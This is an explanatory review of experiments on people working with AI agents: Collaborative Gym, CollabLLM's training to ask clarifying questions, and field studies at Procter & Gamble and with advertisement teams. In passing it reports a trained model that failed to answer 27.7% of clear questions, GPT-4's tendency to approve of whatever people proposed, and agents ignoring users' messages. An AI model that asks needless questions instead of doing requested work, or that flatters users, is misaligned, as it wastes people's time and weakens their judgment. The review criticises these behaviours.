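*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared two GPT-4o agents, one that worked with a person and one that worked alone. The person and the agent shared a workspace in which either could send messages or change the work at any time. Ninety-nine people with relevant expertise or a practical need took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks.

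| Task | Joint result beat the agent alone | 95% interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 76% to 96% | 3.78 |
| Analysing a table of data | 74% | 62% to 86% | 4.06 |
| Reviewing related research for a paper | 66% | 53% to 79% | 3.06 |

The agent working alone had only the person's opening request. If someone asked for a week in Italy and mentioned later that they hated museums, only the collaborating agent could use that information. The results therefore show that people add something useful after their first message, but not that they need to collaborate to add it. A longer opening request might have worked about as well, though people often only discover what they want when they see a draft. Users also judged the results and may have favoured work they had helped to produce. The main experiment had no group working without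 AI, so it can't show whether people do better with AI than without it.

Collaboration can also stop an agent from finishing. In a second test, GPT-4o also played the user and had hidden information about what the user wanted. Each session was limited to 30 steps. The paper's quality scores cover only finished tasks, so the last column below multiplies quality by the share of tasks finished, which counts unfinished tasks as zero.

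| Task | Arrangement | Finished | Quality if finished | Quality counting unfinished work as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Agent alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.516 |
| Trip | With simulated user | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.490 |
| Research review | Agent alone | 96.0% | 0.583 | 0.560 |
| Research review | With simulated user | 97.0% | 0.658 | 0.638 |
| Data analysis | Agent alone | 99.1% | 0.408 | 0.404 |
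| Data analysis | With simulated user | 89.1% | 0.434 | 0.387 |

By this measure, collaboration helped with only one of the three tasks. Failures often happened because the agent ignored the user's messages or repeated its own actions. Real people finished every session, which Shao, Samuel and colleagues attribute to the participants' efforts to complete the task. Part of what people contributed was therefore keeping the agent on course, which a better agent would not need.

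Besides giving instructions, real users changed the work directly in 21% to 32% of their actions, most often in the research review, where they had strong views about how to organise the papers. In another test, 20 professional travel planners and data analysts compared this free arrangement with one in which the person and the agent had to take turns. The free arrangement won 70% of the comparisons.

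### Training a model to ask

An agent that asks the right question early saves the user from having to correct it later. Language models often don't ask, partly because developers usually train them on ratings of single replies, and a full answer tends to get a better rating than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rated each reply by how the conversation went afterwards:

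1. The model writes a possible reply.
2. A second model plays the user and continues the conversation from that reply, more than once.
3. Each continuation gets a score for success at the task, plus a score for how engaging it was, minus a penalty for length.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

In the boiler example, the agent gets a higher reward for asking "How long will the block stand?" than for writing a complete memo immediately. The question leads to the right memo in fewer words, while an agent that writes the memo first has to redo it if the simulated director then mentions the demolition. Someone rating only that first reply would find the complete memo more helpful.

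Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, in this way. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it did not directly answer 27.7% of the clear questions, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. Unnecessary questions waste people's time, and one user complained of having to repeat information.

In a study of 201 online workers who wrote documents with an AI, people were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and spent 10.4% less time. They rated their own documents, and the study did not include people or an AI writing alone. The training made the model a better partner, but we don't know whether people and the AI wrote better documents together than either would have alone.

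### Field experiments on teams with AI

Two large experiments did compare people with and without an AI partner. *The Cybernetic Teammate* randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing a product idea for their own business unit. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then scored the proposals.

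| Arrangement | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people | +0.24 |
| One person with GPT-4 | +0.37 |
| Two people with GPT-4 | +0.39 |

One person with GPT-4 did about as well as two people without it, which is clear evidence of augmentation for individuals. For pairs, adding GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference to average quality. But about 15% of the proposals from pairs with GPT-4 ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those from people working alone without AI.

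The experiment also measured how well people came up with ideas separately from how well they chose between them. Everyone produced five ideas and picked one to develop. People who used GPT-4 had better ideas on average but were worse at recognising their best one. They picked it about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a random choice. The improvement in the ideas more than made up for the worse choices. The researchers suggest that the AI's tendency to approve of whatever people proposed may have weakened their judgment, or that people knew the ideas less well because they hadn't fully worked them out themselves.

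No group's proposals came from GPT-4 alone, so the experiment can't test for synergy. This is a serious gap because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. They may have added a lot through their instructions and choices, or GPT-4 might have done nearly as well without them.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI more freedom. In October 2024, they randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or a GPT-4o agent to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement. It wrote and edited text, chose or generated pictures, and sent messages. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was human until afterwards.

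People with the agent made 50% more advertisements per worker than people in two-person teams, but the two-person teams still made about a third more per team. Human raters preferred the text from teams with the agent and the pictures from two-person teams. The advertisements from teams with the agent were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

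The agent also changed how people worked. Compared with people in human pairs, people paired with the agent sent 56% more messages, made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more of the work. More of their messages gave instructions or discussed plans, and fewer were social. People who delegated more produced better text but more uniform advertisements. Because they chose how much to delegate, other differences between them could explain these links.

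Ju and Aral did not test people or agents working alone, so their study only compares working with a human partner to working with an AI partner. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis included scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Its estimate of synergy for creation tasks was positive but too uncertain to rule out zero.

### What people still add in late 2026

All the agents in these experiments were much weaker than current ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An agent that can work unaided for 40 minutes needs less help with the steps, but it can also spend all that time pursuing the wrong goal. If only the director knows the demolition date, even a more skilled boiler agent couldn't work it out alone, though it might think to ask.

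People also have to notice when the work is going badly and say so, because recent models are poor at detecting this. Hayati and colleagues asked models to read the record of each session and predict how satisfied the professional was with the collaboration. The predictions matched the real ratings only weakly. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking, GPT-6 scored 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.08. The models predicted high ratings too often, so they had trouble telling good collaborations from poor ones.

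People may also contribute by choosing between ideas, since this was the step where people with AI at Procter & Gamble did worse than pairs without it. But *The Cybernetic Teammate* notes that participants may not have used GPT-4 to choose, so the result doesn't show how well a model would choose. A current model might also choose better than GPT-4.
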